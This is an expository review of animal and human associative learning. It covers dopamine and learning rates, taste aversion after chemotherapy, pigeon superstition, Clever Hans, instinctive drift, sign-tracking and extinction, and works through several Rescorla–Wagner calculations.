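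Qian and colleagues could explain the difference with temporal-difference learning. Unannounced rewards make the interval between trials valuable, so the original cue is less of an improvement when it arrives. If another cue announces the extra rewards, that cue acquires the value instead, and the interval keeps almost none. The explanation depends on how the model represents the time between trials, which an experimenter cannot observe directly.

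*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested another prediction of the retrospective model. If mice learn about a cue only when a reward arrives, and learn more from each reward when rewards are rare, the time between rewards should determine how fast they learn. The mice heard a brief tone before each drop of sugar solution, and the researchers varied only the time from each reward to the next tone.

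| Interval | Average number of pairings before mice licked at the tone |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 |
| 60 seconds | 94 |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 |

For intervals from 30 seconds to 10 minutes, a tenfold increase in the interval cut the number of pairings needed to about a tenth, so all four groups needed about the same total time. The hour-long interval did not fit this pattern, which would have predicted learning within 1.3 pairings. Dopamine responses to the tone followed a similar pattern. In an experiment with shock, tripling the interval cut the number of pairings to a third.

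Mice with longer intervals between trials also have fewer trials a day, which might keep sugar more novel. So Burke and colleagues gave another group only six trials a day at 60-second intervals, and these mice still learned slowly. Leaving mice in the chamber for about 55 minutes after six such trials did not speed up learning either, so extra time in the chamber without sugar does not explain why mice with longer intervals learned faster.

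The retrospective model fitted these results best. A standard temporal-difference model could not reproduce the pattern. When the researchers adjusted its learning rate to the interval, it came closer but still needed more total time to learn at long intervals. However, Burke and colleagues acknowledge that an older rule, in which learning speed depends on the ratio of the time between trials to the delay between cue and reward, also predicts the tenfold difference. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) defend the related idea that behaviour depends on how much information a cue provides about when reward will come, and they found that dopamine responses to cues reflected this too. Rapid learning at long intervals is therefore stronger evidence against standard trial-by-trial models than for retrospective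 learning.

If the stored memory is the share of rewards that a cue preceded, presenting the cue without reward should leave it intact, but presenting reward without the cue should erase it. In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) trained mice with two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar half the time. One group then heard only A, without sugar. Another heard A without sugar, mixed with trials in which sugar still followed B half the time. Both groups stopped licking in response to A, and the researchers then extinguished the response to B as well.

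When sugar returned after both tones, the first group licked at A again within a few trials. The second group relearned A as slowly as it had the first time, and 40 per cent of these mice never licked at it again. Suppressing dopamine neurons whenever sugar came after B preserved the memory of A, as the retrospective model predicts.

Theories based on prediction error can explain why ordinary extinction leaves a memory behind by assuming that the mouse treats extinction as a new situation and stores a separate memory for it. On this view, trials with B and sugar might have made the situation seem unchanged, so the mouse overwrote its old memory of A. Jeong and colleagues tested this by separating the two kinds of trial. A third group heard A without sugar for five days, which should have protected the old memory, and received B with sugar only on later days. These mice also relearned A slowly.

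This is the strongest evidence so far for learning triggered by the reward itself. But it comes from the research group that proposed the model, and it does not resolve the problem that Qian and colleagues found with announced rewards. Neither side's model yet explains all the dopamine results, and it is still unclear whether a second-order cue persists because it has its own stored value or because the animal remembers what used to precede something important.

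## How does a coincidence come to be treated as a sign?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the experimenter had arranged a real relation between cue and event. Outside the laboratory, many things happen just before food or illness but are unrelated to it. An animal has only its own experience for telling these coincidences from real signs, and a short experience contains many coincidences.

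### How many cues fit by chance

Suppose an animal can notice 100 features of its surroundings, none of which has any connection with the event. Each is present half the time, independently of the others. On any trial, a given feature has a one in two chance of matching the outcome, which means being present if the event occurs and absent if it doesn't. The number of features that match on every one of *n* trials is then, on average,

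false signs = 100 × (1/2)ⁿ

| Trials | Irrelevant features that match every time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 6 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.0001 |

After six trials, the chance that at least one irrelevant feature has a perfect record is about 79 per cent. A real sign, if one is present, has the same record. An animal that waits for twenty trials will almost never be fooled, but if the event is poisoning, it may not survive that long. An animal that learns faster will therefore sometimes mistake a coincidence for a sign.

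Whether the bargain pays depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the event really will follow the cue, *M* the cost of ignoring the cue when it does, and *F* the cost of responding when it doesn't. Responding pays if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If eating a poisonous food does an animal 50 times as much harm as passing up a harmless one, the animal should avoid any food with more than a 1 in 51 chance (about 2 per cent) of being poisonous. Where other food is plentiful, *F* is small and the animal loses little by being quick to avoid a food. If there is so little else to eat that passing up a harmless food does as much harm as being poisoned, the animal should avoid a food only when *p* is above one half.

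An animal can also reduce the number of false signs by considering fewer features. Rats readily connect illness with tastes but not with sights or sounds. If only four of the 100 features are tastes, a single bout of illness leaves about two possible signs instead of fifty.

### An ice cream before chemotherapy

In 1978, Ilene Bernstein tested whether people also learn from a single coincidence between a taste and an illness. Roitman (2022), in *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans*, describes the study as the first experiment to do so. Some children with cancer ate Mapletoff, an unusual ice cream flavoured with maple and black walnut, 15 to 60 minutes before chemotherapy that causes nausea and vomiting. Others played with a toy before the same kind of treatment. A third group ate the ice cream but then received either a drug that does not upset the stomach or no drug.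 Two to four weeks later, Bernstein offered Mapletoff to all the children.

The review by Curtis, Tan and colleagues (2024), *The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics*, gives these figures for the 41 children:

| Before treatment | Treatment | Chose Mapletoff when offered it later |
|---|---|---|
| Mapletoff | Causes nausea | 21% |
| Toy | Causes nausea | 67% |
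| Mapletoff | Does not cause nausea, or no treatment | 73% |

The children who had played with a toy show that chemotherapy had not put patients off ice cream in general, and the third group shows that children did not simply dislike the flavour. When Bernstein let the children choose between Mapletoff and another unusual flavour, those who had eaten Mapletoff before nauseating treatment, just once and months earlier, ate as much ice cream as the others but avoided Mapletoff.

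Curtis and colleagues gave the study their lowest quality rating because of problems with the selection of children, the lack of blinding and the statistical analysis. Each group had so few children that the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 21 per cent and the other two figures is large. In *Development of food aversions during illness*, Bernstein (1994) reports that she and a colleague found similar results in adults.

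The ice cream did not cause the nausea, but Bernstein notes that strong aversions develop even in patients who clearly understand that the food did not make them ill. Rats can form an aversion even if they are fully anaesthetised when they are given the drug and for some time afterwards, so this learning apparently does not require the animal to work out what caused the illness, or even to be awake.

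In *Incidence and impact of food aversions among patients with cancer*, Suka, Katsube and colleagues (2024) followed 243 adults receiving chemotherapy at a Tokyo hospital. Of these, 56 (23 per cent) began to avoid particular foods, most often rice or bread, meat and greasy food. Patients with aversions also tended to lose weight. The study relied on questionnaires and had no untreated comparison group, so it can't show how many of the aversions arose because a food happened to coincide with nausea.

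### Why familiar foods are safer

Bernstein considers novelty perhaps the most important factor in whether a food is vulnerable to an aversion. She and Goehler implanted pumps in rats to release lithium chloride, which causes nausea, continuously for eight days. Rats given a new diet at the start of the infusion ate much less and came to dislike the diet. Rats that received the same drug but stayed on their usual chow ate almost as much as before and formed no significant aversion.

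Earlier harmless exposure to a cue slows later learning about it, an effect known as latent inhibition. It makes sense as a way of weighing evidence. One simple estimate of how likely a food is to cause illness adds one to the number of illnesses and two to the number of meals:

estimated chance of illness = (illnesses + 1) / (meals + 2)

If a rat falls ill after its first meal of a new food, the estimate is 2/3, but if it falls ill after 200 harmless meals, the estimate is 2/203, or about 1 per cent. That is below the 2 per cent at which avoidance was worthwhile in the earlier example. The estimate is lower for a familiar food because the rat has already eaten it many times without falling ill.

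The Rescorla–Wagner rule does not produce this effect. While the rat eats its chow without falling ill, it expects no illness and none occurs, so the prediction error is zero. The chow's associative strength therefore stays at zero, the same as a new food's. Pearce and Hall's theory can explain the difference, because a rat that has learned to expect nothing after its chow would stop attending to it.

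Familiarity does not fully protect a food from aversion. In a later study by Bernstein, which Curtis and colleagues also review, children lost their liking for familiar foods more often after nauseating chemotherapy than after other treatment or none (62.5 against 35.4 per cent). But the tendency to form aversions to new foods instead is strong enough to be useful. Suka and colleagues cite several studies in which patients ate an unfamiliar "scapegoat" food within an hour before chemotherapy and developed an aversion to it rather than to their usual diet.

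Variety also limits the damage from false signs. Rats with tumours came to dislike the new diet they were eating as the tumour grew. They ate nearly twice as much when Bernstein and Sigmundi offered them a different food. Rats that received a new food every three days ate more than rats that had a single, initially very tasty food throughout. An animal that mistakenly avoids one food loses less if it has another to eat.

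### Pigeons and free food

A coincidence can also link an event to something the animal has just done. In 1948 the American psychologist B. F. Skinner gave eight hungry pigeons five seconds of access to food every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. As he reported in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, six of them developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

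Skinner explained these habits by accidental reward, and Brown and Jenkins later explained key pecking the same way at first. Whatever the bird happens to be doing when food arrives becomes more likely, and so is more likely to be rewarded again. To show how persistent such a habit could be, Skinner stopped the food for a bird that hopped from side to side when food came once a minute. The bird hopped more than 10,000 more times before the hopping nearly ceased. He called this a sort of superstition, because the bird behaved as if its hopping produced the food.

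In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure but recorded what each bird did each second between feedings. Four pigeons received free food, in some sessions every 12 seconds and in others at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Their behaviour settled into two phases. Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped their wings or moved along the wall, and these activities varied from bird to bird. As the next feeding approached, all four pecked at the wall that held the food opening.

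Accidental reward might explain why birds differ, but not why they should all end up pecking. The early sessions are even harder to explain this way. At first, three of the four birds most often put their heads into the food opening, and this was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. By Skinner's account, this behavior should have grown stronger, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird never pecked the wall in its first seven sessions, then pecked it regularly from the eighth. The more varied activities rarely coincided with food, and Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of the striking habits Skinner described in his birds were of this kind.

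Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested more directly whether accidental reward could maintain a habit. They first rewarded two pigeons for turning in circles and two for pecking the wall, then delivered food every 15 seconds whatever the birds did. Both habits often coincided with food at first, so accidental reward should have maintained them. Instead, they faded quickly, and all four birds began stepping from side to side along the food wall, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. Most birds in these experiments did the same but seldom pecked, so the behaviour was not simply a copy of eating either.

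After Skinner extinguished his bird's hop a second time and restored the food, the bird developed a different habit, walking about the cage. He attributed the change to a new accident. Timberlake and Lucas stopped the food for 12 sessions and then restored it for four of their birds, which went back to the same movements along the wall. Rewarding birds for staying near the food opening did not consistently increase that behaviour. When Timberlake and Lucas withheld food from four other birds for staying there, all four still began to do so, although only one kept it up at a high level.

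#### What remains of accidental reward

Accidental reward can still keep a response going once it is established. Neuringer (1970), in *Superstitious key pecking after three peck-produced reinforcements*, rewarded untrained pigeons for their first three pecks at a key, then gave them grain regardless of what they did. They kept pecking the key for about 50 sessions. According to the replication records of FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, Gleeson and colleagues successfully repeated the experiment in 1989.

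Pigeons tend to peck anyway when food is due, so the three rewards may have determined where the birds pecked more than whether they pecked. Staddon and Simmelhag found evidence for this in birds that had to peck a key for food. Between feedings, these birds behaved in much the same pattern as birds given free food, and the requirement seemed mainly to determine where they pecked. Timberlake and Lucas suggested that a lit key might be a better target than a bare wall, which could explain why Neuringer's birds kept pecking while theirs stopped.

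A few accidental rewards thus seem able to select among acts a hungry pigeon already tends to perform, or to direct those acts to a particular place. The experiments give much less support to Skinner's stronger claim that accidental rewards alone can turn whatever the bird was doing into a habit.

### Remedies that do nothing

People make a related mistake when they take a remedy for an illness that usually goes away by itself. Helena Matute, Ion Yarritu and Miguel Vadillo studied this in *Illusions of causality at the heart of pseudoscience* (2011). They showed volunteers the cases of 100 fictitious patients, some of whom had taken a remedy. Eighty per cent of patients recovered whether they had taken it or not. For one group of volunteers, 80 of the 100 patients had taken the remedy:

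| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the remedy | 64 | 16 |
| Did not take it | 16 | 4 |

Of the 80 patients who took the remedy, 64 recovered, as did 16 of the 20 who didn't take it. The contingency is 64/80 − 16/20 = 0, so the remedy is useless. Yet the volunteers who saw these cases tended to judge it effective. The illusion was weaker in another group of volunteers, who saw only 20 patients take the remedy and many more recover without it than the first group had seen.

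How often the good outcome occurs also matters. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students how much control they had over a green light that came on equally often whether they pressed a button or not. Students who were not depressed thought they had much more control when the light came on 75 per cent of the time than when it came on 25 per cent.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts both effects while learning is incomplete. Treat the remedy as one cue and everything else about being ill as a background cue that is always present. When a treated patient recovers early on, both cues gain strength, because neither yet predicts recovery. Only untreated patients can show that the background predicts recovery just as well without the remedy. With a learning rate of 0.1 for each cue, the remedy's average strength after 100 patients is:

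| | 80% recover | 20% recover |
|---|---|---|
| 80% take the remedy | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 20% take the remedy | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The correct value is zero in every case. The remedy looks best when the remedy and recovery are common, because that is when they coincide most often. After 500 patients, even the highest of these values would fall below 0.01. But someone who takes the remedy every time they are ill has no untreated cases to learn from. The rule would then credit the remedy and the background equally, and if 80 per cent of illnesses ended well, the remedy's strength would stay at about 0.4 however many illnesses followed.

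### A horse that could count

A cue can also have a real and lasting relation to the event without the trainer ever noticing it. In Berlin around 1900, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten taught his horse Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof, and rewarded correct answers with food. Hans appeared to add, read and tell the time. A commission found no trickery in 1904, and Hans could answer other people when von Osten was absent.

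In an investigation published in 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied what the questioner knew. When he held up a numbered card, Hans nearly always tapped the right number if the questioner had seen the card. If only the horse could see it, fewer than one answer in ten was right. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinkers. When these hid the questioner, Hans usually failed even if the questioner knew the answer.

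Hans therefore needed to see someone who knew the answer. Pfungst watched the questioners and found that they bent forward slightly after asking, to look at the hoof, and raised their heads slightly when the taps reached the right number. The first movement started Hans tapping, and the second stopped him. Pfungst could start and stop him by making the movements on purpose, without asking a question. He also played the horse's part in the laboratory, tapping with his hand while people thought of a number. With nearly all of the 25 people he tested, he could tell from their head movements when to stop. Most of them did not know they were moving.

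*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by small differences in the colour of its walls. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the different paints, and the apparent skill disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. The paper cites no published data for this, only a conversation with the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which he confirmed by email in 2019, so it is much weaker evidence than Pfungst's tests.

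The link between Mapletoff and nausea was a chance correlation in a single trial, and further ordinary helpings of the ice cream would have shown no relation. The questioner's head movements, however, went with the right answer in every lesson, because the people who knew the answer were the people who moved. The smell of the paint went with its colour just as reliably. Twenty trials remove nearly all the chance matches among 100 features, but the smell would still match the colour after 2,000 trials in the same maze. Geirhos and colleagues draw the same distinction in machine learning between features that fit only the training examples and features that also work on new examples of the same kind.

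A researcher can detect a chance correlation by collecting more data under the same conditions. To detect an unintended cue, someone has to suspect it and then separate it from the intended one, as Pfungst did with a card that the questioner couldn't see. More lessons would only have given von Osten more correct answers. Hans was right about how to get food, since he reliably earned it by stopping when a head went up.

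## When does responding to the cue defeat its purpose?

Hans reliably earned food by watching his questioner's head, but other trained animals lose food because of what they do to a cue. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes several cases from the Brelands' own business, which used Skinner's methods to train more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, fairs and television commercials.

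### The raccoon and the pigs

The Brelands tried to train a tame raccoon to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box for food. It easily learned to pick up a coin, but once they added the box, it had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. When each reward required two coins, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it never earned food, and the Brelands gave up their planned display.

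Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank several feet away, usually four or five coins for one reward. At first they did this quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin, push it along with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and it no longer got enough to eat in a day. The Brelands wondered whether the pigs were not hungry enough, but the habit grew stronger even when they were much hungrier.

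Chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide. About a fifth of them began dragging the capsules back into the cage and hammering them on the floor, and some did this with more than half of their capsules. They had pecked correctly while the capsules lay still, and the grabbing almost always began after the capsules started to roll down the slide.

The Brelands recognised these movements as each species' inborn ways of getting food. A raccoon may rub the shell off a crayfish, pigs root in the ground, and chickens hammer seed pods and insects. The Brelands called the change instinctive drift, meaning that learned behaviour drifts towards instinctive behaviour even if this delays or prevents the reward. The animals were working harder than the task required, so laziness could not explain the change.

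Instinct explains where the movements came from, but not why the animals directed them at coins or why the trouble grew with training. A later explanation is that the coin had become a cue for food. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) describes the Brelands' animals as holding on to a "food-predicting object" and relates such behaviour to a conflict between Pavlovian and instrumental learning. The raccoon had learned that dropping the coin earned food. But each reward also paired the coin with food again, which made the coin more attractive and harder to drop. A slow pig still received food after its coins, so it did not learn to stop expecting food after coins.

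William Timberlake and colleagues tested this explanation in 1982 by rolling ball bearings past rats shortly before food arrived. The rats seized and gnawed the bearings, although they did not have to touch them to get the food. This behavior seems to require both instinct and conditioning. The food activates the animal's feeding system, and an object that signals food becomes something to root, rub or gnaw. The Brelands' own evidence is weaker because they described striking cases from their work and had no comparison animals whose coins were unrelated to food.

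Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) treated instinctive drift and autoshaping as related problems. In their theory, a situation produces certain behaviour before any reward has strengthened it, and reward then eliminates the alternatives to the rewarded behaviour. If a coin that signals food keeps producing rubbing, rewarding the animal for dropping the coin may not be enough to eliminate the rubbing.

### A peck that cancels the food

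The Brelands' animals got their food late, but under an omission schedule, which Harris and colleagues used with rats, the response cancels the food altogether. David and Harriet Williams introduced this schedule for pecking in 1969. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes their experiment. A key lit up for 6 seconds and grain followed, but if the pigeon pecked the key, the peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial.

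For ten pigeons, this rule applied from the start, so pecking the lit key always cancelled the grain due on that trial. All ten began to peck, and all but one continued. The Williamses first gave other pigeons food for pecking, then switched them to the omission schedule. These birds pecked only slightly less and continued for more than 1,000 trials. In an earlier experiment by Fred Sheffield, a dog called Vicki kept salivating through 800 trials in which salivating cancelled the food.

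The schedule itself helps to keep the pecking going. Each peck cancels the food, which weakens the key as a cue, and the bird pecks less. The light then leads to food more often, which strengthens the cue again. Suppose the bird pecks on a share *p* of trials. Food follows the light on the remaining 1 − *p*, and under the Rescorla–Wagner rule the key's strength settles at that value. If the bird's chance of pecking is *k* times the strength of the key, the two balance when

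*p* = *k*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = *k* / (1 + *k*)

The bird loses half its food if *k* is 1 and a fifth if *k* is 0.25. Pecking never stops completely in this calculation, because a bird that stopped would get food after every light and so start again. But the calculation leaves out instrumental learning, and a bird that fully learned that pecking loses it food would stop.

#### How strong is the effect?

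Pigeons do learn something about the penalty for pecking. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave the same birds two kinds of trial. Pecking a red key cancelled the food, while on trials with a white key food came regardless of pecking, as often as the bird had obtained it with the red key. Without this matching, pecking might have differed just because food followed one colour more often. The penalty affected the pigeons' pecking but did not eliminate it.

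Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, suggested that the pigeons were making two kinds of peck, long and short. Only the frequency of long pecks depended on their consequences, and the birds' first pecks at a key were short whatever the procedure. Schwartz and Williams attributed the short pecks to the pigeon's normal feeding behaviour. On this account, an omission schedule can discourage long pecks while the food that still arrives keeps producing short ones.

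Federico Sanabria and colleagues later found much less harmful pecking than the Williamses had. One possible reason is that Sanabria's key stayed lit for a fixed time even if the bird pecked it, whereas the Williamses' key went dark at the first peck. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the two groups of pigeons may also have contained different proportions of birds drawn to the cue. Researchers know this kind of variation mainly from rats.

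### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

In the usual experiment, a metal lever slides into the chamber for 8 seconds, and then a food pellet drops into a nearby cup whatever the rat does. Some rats go to the lever and sniff, grasp or bite it, which is called sign-tracking. Others wait at the cup, which is called goal-tracking. In the 1930s, Karl Zener noticed a similar difference in dogs that heard a bell before food. Some moved towards the bell, while others glanced at it and then stared at the food pan.

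In *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012) pooled results from 1,878 rats. They scored each rat from −1 (responded only to the cup) to +1 (responded only to the lever). The score is the average of three lever–cup comparisons, which cover the number of responses, the share of trials with a response and the speed of the first response. A rat that pressed the lever 30 times and entered the cup 10 times would score (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5 for number of responses. After five days, 35 per cent of the rats scored at least 0.5 and counted as sign-trackers, 30 per cent scored −0.5 or lower and counted as goal-trackers, and the other 35 per cent fell in between. Meyer and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary.

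Both kinds of rat learn that the lever signals food, and they learn their responses at about the same rate. Rats that receive the lever and the food at unrelated times develop neither response. The difference is that sign-trackers also come to want the lever. When rats can make the lever appear briefly, without food, by poking their noses into a hole, sign-trackers poke more than the other kind. A rat's score correlated with this extra effort at 0.62 and 0.64 in two sets of data. Psychologists call the attractiveness of such a cue its incentive salience.

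#### Why the lever and not the cup?

Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019), in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*, give a reason why the lever might become more attractive than the cup. The lever appears only when food is about to come. The cup is there all the time, and a rat that visits it between trials finds it empty. In the model, each interval between trials reduces the cup's value by a fixed fraction *u*:

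new value of cup = (1 − *u*) × old value of cup

In the model, the food cup loses a fraction *u* of its value during each interval between trials. This fraction is 0.01 for short intervals and 0.1 for long ones, because a rat has time to visit the empty cup more often during a long interval. A cup worth 0.5 would fall to 0.495 after one short interval or 0.45 after one long interval, and the loss recurs after every trial. The model therefore predicts more goal-tracking, in which the rat approaches the cup rather than the cue, when trials follow each other quickly. An experiment by Lee and colleagues confirmed this.

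The same model, which Lesaint and colleagues developed, combines two ways of choosing an action. A planning system works out where each action leads. A second system only learns how valuable each object is and favours actions directed at valuable objects. The model adds their results:

score of an action = (1 − *ω*) × advantage + *ω* × value of the object

The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than the best available one, and *ω* (omega) is the weight of the second system. Suppose food is worth 1 and the lit key in an omission schedule has acquired a value of 0.5. Holding back is the best action, so its advantage is 0, and the model adds nothing to it for the key, so its score is also 0. Pecking loses the food, so its advantage is −1. Two pigeons can know this equally well and still act differently if they differ in *ω*. If *ω* is 0.9, pecking scores −0.1 + 0.45 = 0.35,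 and the pigeon will tend to peck. If *ω* is 0.2, pecking scores −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7, and the pigeon will mostly hold back.

Lesaint and colleagues reproduced the Williamses' results with simulated sign-trackers and Sanabria's with simulated goal-trackers. They chose the model's settings by hand and did not simulate the difference in procedure, so the model shows only that variation among birds could explain the disagreement. The model also reproduces the Williamses' finding that pigeons unable to stop pecking could switch to a second lit key where pecking did no harm.

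#### Dopamine

Comparing sign-trackers with goal-trackers can show whether dopamine signals that reward is coming or makes a cue attractive. If it signals that reward is coming, its release in response to the lever should grow equally in both groups, since both learn what the lever predicts. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, measured release in the nucleus accumbens over six days. They used two lines of rats bred for how much they moved about in a new place. One line consistently became sign-trackers and the other goal-trackers.

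In the sign-trackers, dopamine release in response to the lever increased with training and release in response to the food decreased, as a prediction-error signal should. In the goal-trackers, neither changed much, even though they had also learned to anticipate the food. Ordinary rats showed the same difference. Each group had only five or six rats.

Flagel and colleagues then trained other rats for seven days under flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, and tested them without it on the eighth day. Rats from the sign-tracking line did not go to the lever, so they had not learned to approach it under the drug. Rats from the goal-tracking line went to the cup as much as rats that had never received the drug. Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine is needed to learn sign-tracking but not goal-tracking.

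Roughley and Killcross (2019), in *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, obtained a less clear-cut result. They used a strain in which more than 95 per cent of rats sign-track to a lever, and produced goal-tracking with a clicking sound, which gives a rat nothing to approach. Rats trained under flupenthixol seemed to have learned normally to visit the food tray when they heard the click, but the drug had also reduced their visits at other times. When Roughley and Killcross subtracted each rat's visits just before the click, the drugged rats showed less learning. Tests with more selective drugs suggested that rats need the D1 family of dopamine receptors to learn either response, but need the D2 family only to learn sign-tracking.

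The two experiments may not contradict each other. Rats go to the food tray when they hear a click, even those that would prefer to approach a lever, and the visits of these lever-preferring rats may depend on different processes from those of natural goal-trackers. Still, Roughley and Killcross's results make it unsafe to say that learning to goal-track doesn't require dopamine. The evidence that dopamine matters for learning to approach a lever is stronger, because both experiments found this effect.

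### When the reward has lost its value

If a lever's appeal no longer depends on the food it signals, a sign-tracker should keep responding to the lever after the food is devalued. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, tested this with 48 rats and a lever that signalled sugar solution. After training, half the rats drank sugar in their home cages and then received an injection that made them ill. The others received the sugar and the injection on different days. When the lever returned without sugar, the rats with an aversion to sugar pressed it more than they had in training. They tended to make fewer visits to the place where the sugar had been delivered. Later the same day, many of them refused to drink any sugar.

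Nearly all of the change came from the rats that had preferred the sugar receptacle during training. They visited it less and pressed the lever more, perhaps because they were no longer occupied with the receptacle. The rats that had preferred the lever hardly changed either response. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the receptacle had become attractive to these rats, so that their visits to it were a form of sign-tracking. But few of the rats in the study would have counted as sign-trackers in other laboratories. The researchers divided the rats at the median score, which was −0.47, so the upper half included many rats that went to the receptacle more than to the lever.

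Other experiments contradict the conclusion that sign-tracking resists devaluation. In 1982, Cleland and Davey found that devaluation reduced lever pressing in rats that had learned about two levers and two rewards, with the pairings reversed several times. In a preliminary report in 2014, Derman and Delamater also used two levers with distinguishable rewards and found that devaluation affected sign-tracking. Cinotti and colleagues note that Derman and colleagues have since disputed the claim of resistance, but they also cite two further studies that support Morrison and colleagues.

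The salt-depleted rats of Robinson and Berridge, which suddenly nibbled a lever they had always avoided, are also evidence against the idea that sign-tracking ignores the reward. That experiment also used more than one lever, each with its own outcome. A rat that has to tell two rewards apart may keep a more detailed memory of each, whereas a rat with one lever and one reward may need only a general sense that the lever is good. Morrison and colleagues similarly suggest that the complexity of the task matters. Sign-tracking can persist after the reward loses its value, but whether it does seems to depend on the training.

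### From rats to human addiction

Cues for drugs can be as attractive as cues for food. Meyer and colleagues report that rats that sign-track to a food lever later work harder for cocaine than goal-trackers do, and are more likely to start seeking it again when a cocaine cue appears after they have stopped. *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders*, a 2026 review, also describes sign-trackers as more likely to escalate their drug use, citing animal studies. A food test given before a rat has ever had a drug can therefore help predict how it later responds to drugs.

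It is harder to test whether people differ in the same way. Bode, Krasniqi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When cues take the wheel* that adults rarely approach a cue openly in the laboratory, so researchers have to infer sign-tracking indirectly. They may measure how long a person looks at a reward cue, or how much a colour once linked to a high reward slows the person down when it appears as a distraction. These measures may have something in common with a rat biting a lever, but nobody has shown that they measure the same trait.

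Evidence linking attraction to reward cues with addiction and overeating is mixed. In several studies, people whose attention was more easily caught by reward cues drank more or had more alcohol problems, but a study that presented the task as a game did not find this. In animals, repeated exposure to alcohol and its cues can increase sign-tracking, but rat strains bred to prefer alcohol do not consistently sign-track more. Rats also sign-track more when the reward is uncertain, as it is in a slot machine, which suggests that uncertainty has a specific influence in gambling. Some rats that later became obese were already more drawn to food cues, but other studies found no such relation.

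A more direct test in people is whether a cue changes what they do. In Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer, a person or animal learns separately that a cue precedes a reward and that an action earns one. The experimenter then measures whether the cue alone increases the action. Bode and colleagues describe a study in which people who had stopped drinking responded to alcohol cues in this test much as other people did, but activity in the nucleus accumbens during such a test predicted who would relapse. Bode and colleagues conclude that people with alcohol problems can largely still adjust to what an outcome is worth, while some are more easily influenced by cues.

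The human evidence supports the idea that learned cues contribute to craving and relapse. It does not yet show that people divide into sign-trackers and goal-trackers, or that a tendency to sign-track causes addiction. Bode and colleagues say it is unresolved whether a strong reaction to cues comes before heavy drinking or results from it.

### Extinction

In all the pigeon and rat examples so far, the cue would still have led to food if the animal had not responded to it. A response also loses its purpose when the event stops coming. Extinction then reduces the response, and the obvious explanation is that the animal unlearns the connection. The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats extinction this way, since each trial without the event lowers the cue's strength and only another pairing can raise it again.

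But responses often return without any further pairing, an effect called spontaneous recovery. After a 23-minute rest, Pavlov's dog salivated more to the metronome than it had at the end of extinction. In 2002, Gregory Quirk extinguished rats' fear of a tone and tested them at various intervals afterward. Their freezing returned gradually, and had returned fully after about ten days. When he extinguished it a second time, it faded faster than before. So the rats had kept the memory that the tone meant shock, along with some of what they learned during the first extinction.

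#### Renewal in another place

Mark Bouton and Dale King showed in 1983 that the effect of extinction depends strongly on where it happens. Rats learned to fear a tone in one box, then heard it without shock in either the same box or a different one. Fear declined equally fast in both groups, so their fear of the tone had carried over to the new box. When all the rats were tested in the first box, fear returned in those that had lost it in the other box. Later experiments also found this effect, called renewal, in places where the animals had neither learned the fear nor lost it.

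The Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain some renewal if the second box counts as a cue. Suppose the tone starts extinction with a strength of 1 and the new box with 0, and both have the same learning rate. They lose strength equally until their sum is 0, which leaves the tone at 0.5 and the box at −0.5. The box is now a safety signal, and its negative strength cancels the tone's remaining strength, so the tone stops losing strength. Outside this box, the tone again predicts shock, at half its original strength.

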